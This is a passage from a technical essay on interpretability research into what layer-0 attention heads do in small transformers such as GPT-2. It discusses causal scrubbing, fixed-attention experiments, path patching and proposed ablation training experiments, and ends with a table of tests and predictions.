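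This test could give the wrong result for heads that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. The forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes such heads in layer 0 of a two-layer model. Like head 1 in GPT-2 small, they write much the same thing however many copies there are. If we force them to spread their attention by position, they start to copy unrelated words, and their context-free function appears to depend on context.

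The post shows how to correct for this. In its experiments, layer 0's attention patterns came from a different text, and the induction heads had access to only the last few real tokens. This recovered 76% of the loss that depends on those heads. Treating three of the copy-matching heads as if they always attended to the current token raised the figure to 86%. (The post's scores cover only tokens after which induction tends to help, and errors at different tokens can cancel out, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table above.) The same correction would suit head 1 in GPT-2 small, although GPT-2's position vectors make the copies slightly different.

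A fixed pattern would still have some exceptions. The previous-token head in the post's model skips the apostrophe in "I've" and attends to "I", because the tokenizer splits that apostrophe into two meaningless pieces. Allowing separate patterns for quotation marks and a few common words recovered another 3 points.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested fixed attention in full-sized BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models, which read text in both directions and fill in missing words. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, in every layer at once, then froze the model and trained a small classifier on its vectors. Across six tasks, scores fell by 8% on average. The table gives some scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version in which each token attends only to itself.

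| Attention | Judging grammar | Inference between sentences | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average pattern | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token only to itself | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Finding names depends heavily on other tokens, but mostly on tokens in predictable places. Judging grammar needs attention that responds to the words. But the trained classifier may hide some of the damage. Performance fell more on the models' own task of filling in missing words. The log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2, which multiplies the perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5 if the logarithm is natural. Hassid and colleagues think this happens because the models are specialised for that task, not because the task needs more attention. Since they changed all layers together, the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes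 from layer 0.

### Following one early head to one later reader

The structured account claims that particular components read particular early signals. Path patching tests such a claim directly. To isolate a path, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write out the model so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the text. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output is

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

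With four identical copies, this is the ordinary model. Changing only $x_3$ alters what layer 1 receives from layer 0 and nothing else.

For layer 0, the replacement text should have the same token at the same position as the original. The patch then keeps the context-free part, and narrow cleanup predicts no effect on the reader. In GPT-2 small, good candidates for this test are the paths from head 0.1 to the later heads that steer attention away from a repeated name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues established that connection in sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the test would examine it in ordinary web text wherever a name occurs twice. Another candidate is the route from the six contextual heads through neuron 704 to whatever reads that neuron.

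Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the choice of replacement matters. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where a larger number should follow. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of any number following from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing that input with one from a prompt containing a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The head seems to help the model recognise that there is a number, whichever number it is. Similarly, if a replacement came from a prompt with a different current token, the experiment could not separate the effect of losing the enriched token from the effect of losing context.

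The results are less tidy on ordinary text than on chosen tasks. The standard induction circuit describes repeated phrases well, but it explained only 28% of what the two induction heads did in the small model. In an article that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then "Newport" again, the intact model predicts "Folk". The next word is "Jazz", and the patched model does better there because it is worse at induction. One of the heads also raises the probability of words that have appeared before, without matching what came before them. Allowing for this behaviour raised the score from 55% to 74%.

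Patching a single path can have no effect even when that path matters. Suppose five heads each signal that a name has occurred before, and a later component responds to the majority signal. Patching any two of the heads changes nothing, and the remaining three look sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore warn that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Patching groups of heads as well as single ones would reduce this problem. Averaging the absolute change at each token also helps, because increases at some tokens then can't cancel out decreases at others.

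### Training without attention in layer 0

All of these tests alter a finished model, whose later layers have adapted to layer 0 as it is. Training new models avoids that problem. A proposed comparison uses three models of GPT-2 small's size, with the same data and several random starting points for each:

- an ordinary model;
- a model without attention in layer 0;
- a model without attention in layer 1, to show what losing any one attention block costs.

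To keep the number of weights equal, the layer that loses its attention gets a wider MLP, with 4,608 neurons in place of 3,072.

If narrow cleanup is right, the model without attention in layer 0 should perform about as well as the ordinary model, and its layer 1 should do much the same work as the ordinary model's layer 1. If broad cleanup is right, the model without layer 0 attention should join split words about one layer later. If the structured account is right, duplicate detection and the topic summary should reappear in layer 1, and processes that build on them should also finish later.

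Equal loss wouldn't refute the structured account, because a twelve-layer model may be able to move a function from layer 0 to layer 1. The comparison is more revealing in shallow models. Removing attention from layer 0 of a two-layer model leaves one attention block, and experiments already show that such models are hard to train on induction. Repeating the comparison at 3, 4, 6 and 12 layers would show how quickly the disadvantage disappears with depth. This would test whether layer 0's attention is necessary. Ordinary models may use it even if layer 1 could take over its function, so tests on trained models would still be needed to show whether they do.

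A study that takes less compute could repeat the variance split and the table substitution on saved copies of a model from different stages of training, which the Pythia suite provides. If the narrow cleanup account is right, the single-token table should work well at every stage. If later layers come to rely on early signals, the table should start to work less well at about the time the components that use those signals form. Induction heads are a good test case because they appear during a short period early in training.

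Layer 0's role can change during training, as it did in the small transformer whose layer 0 heads at first contributed directly to predictions. An early snapshot could therefore support the idea that layer 0 makes simple guesses, even if the finished layer mainly prepares information for later layers. Researchers have held parts of induction circuits at fixed values during training to find out which parts delay the rest. Holding layer 0's output at its single-token average in the same way would show which later circuits can't form without its context-dependent parts.

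### Tests and predictions

| Test on layer 0 | Narrow cleanup | Broad cleanup | Structured | Closest published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the variance | Context-free share near 100% | Context-free and local shares together near 100% | Other shares above zero, possibly tiny | Splits by position and text, or by token and task |
| Replace output with averages | Single-token table is enough | Three-token table is enough | Clear loss remains even with three tokens | Autoencoders with a token table, in later layers |
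| Exchange distant text | No change | No change | Predictions shift towards the new text | Splicing in a two-layer model |
| Keep only the positional kernel | No change | Harm at split words | Duplicate detection fails and topic summary mostly survives | Average attention in all layers of BERT-type models |
| Patch one head to one reader | No effect if the token stays the same | Effects only for word pieces | The named reader changes as predicted | Chosen sentences in GPT-2 small and web text in a two-layer model |
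| Train without layer 0 attention | Little or no cost | Words join a layer later | Functions reappear in layer 1 | One-layer and two-layer models on induction tasks |
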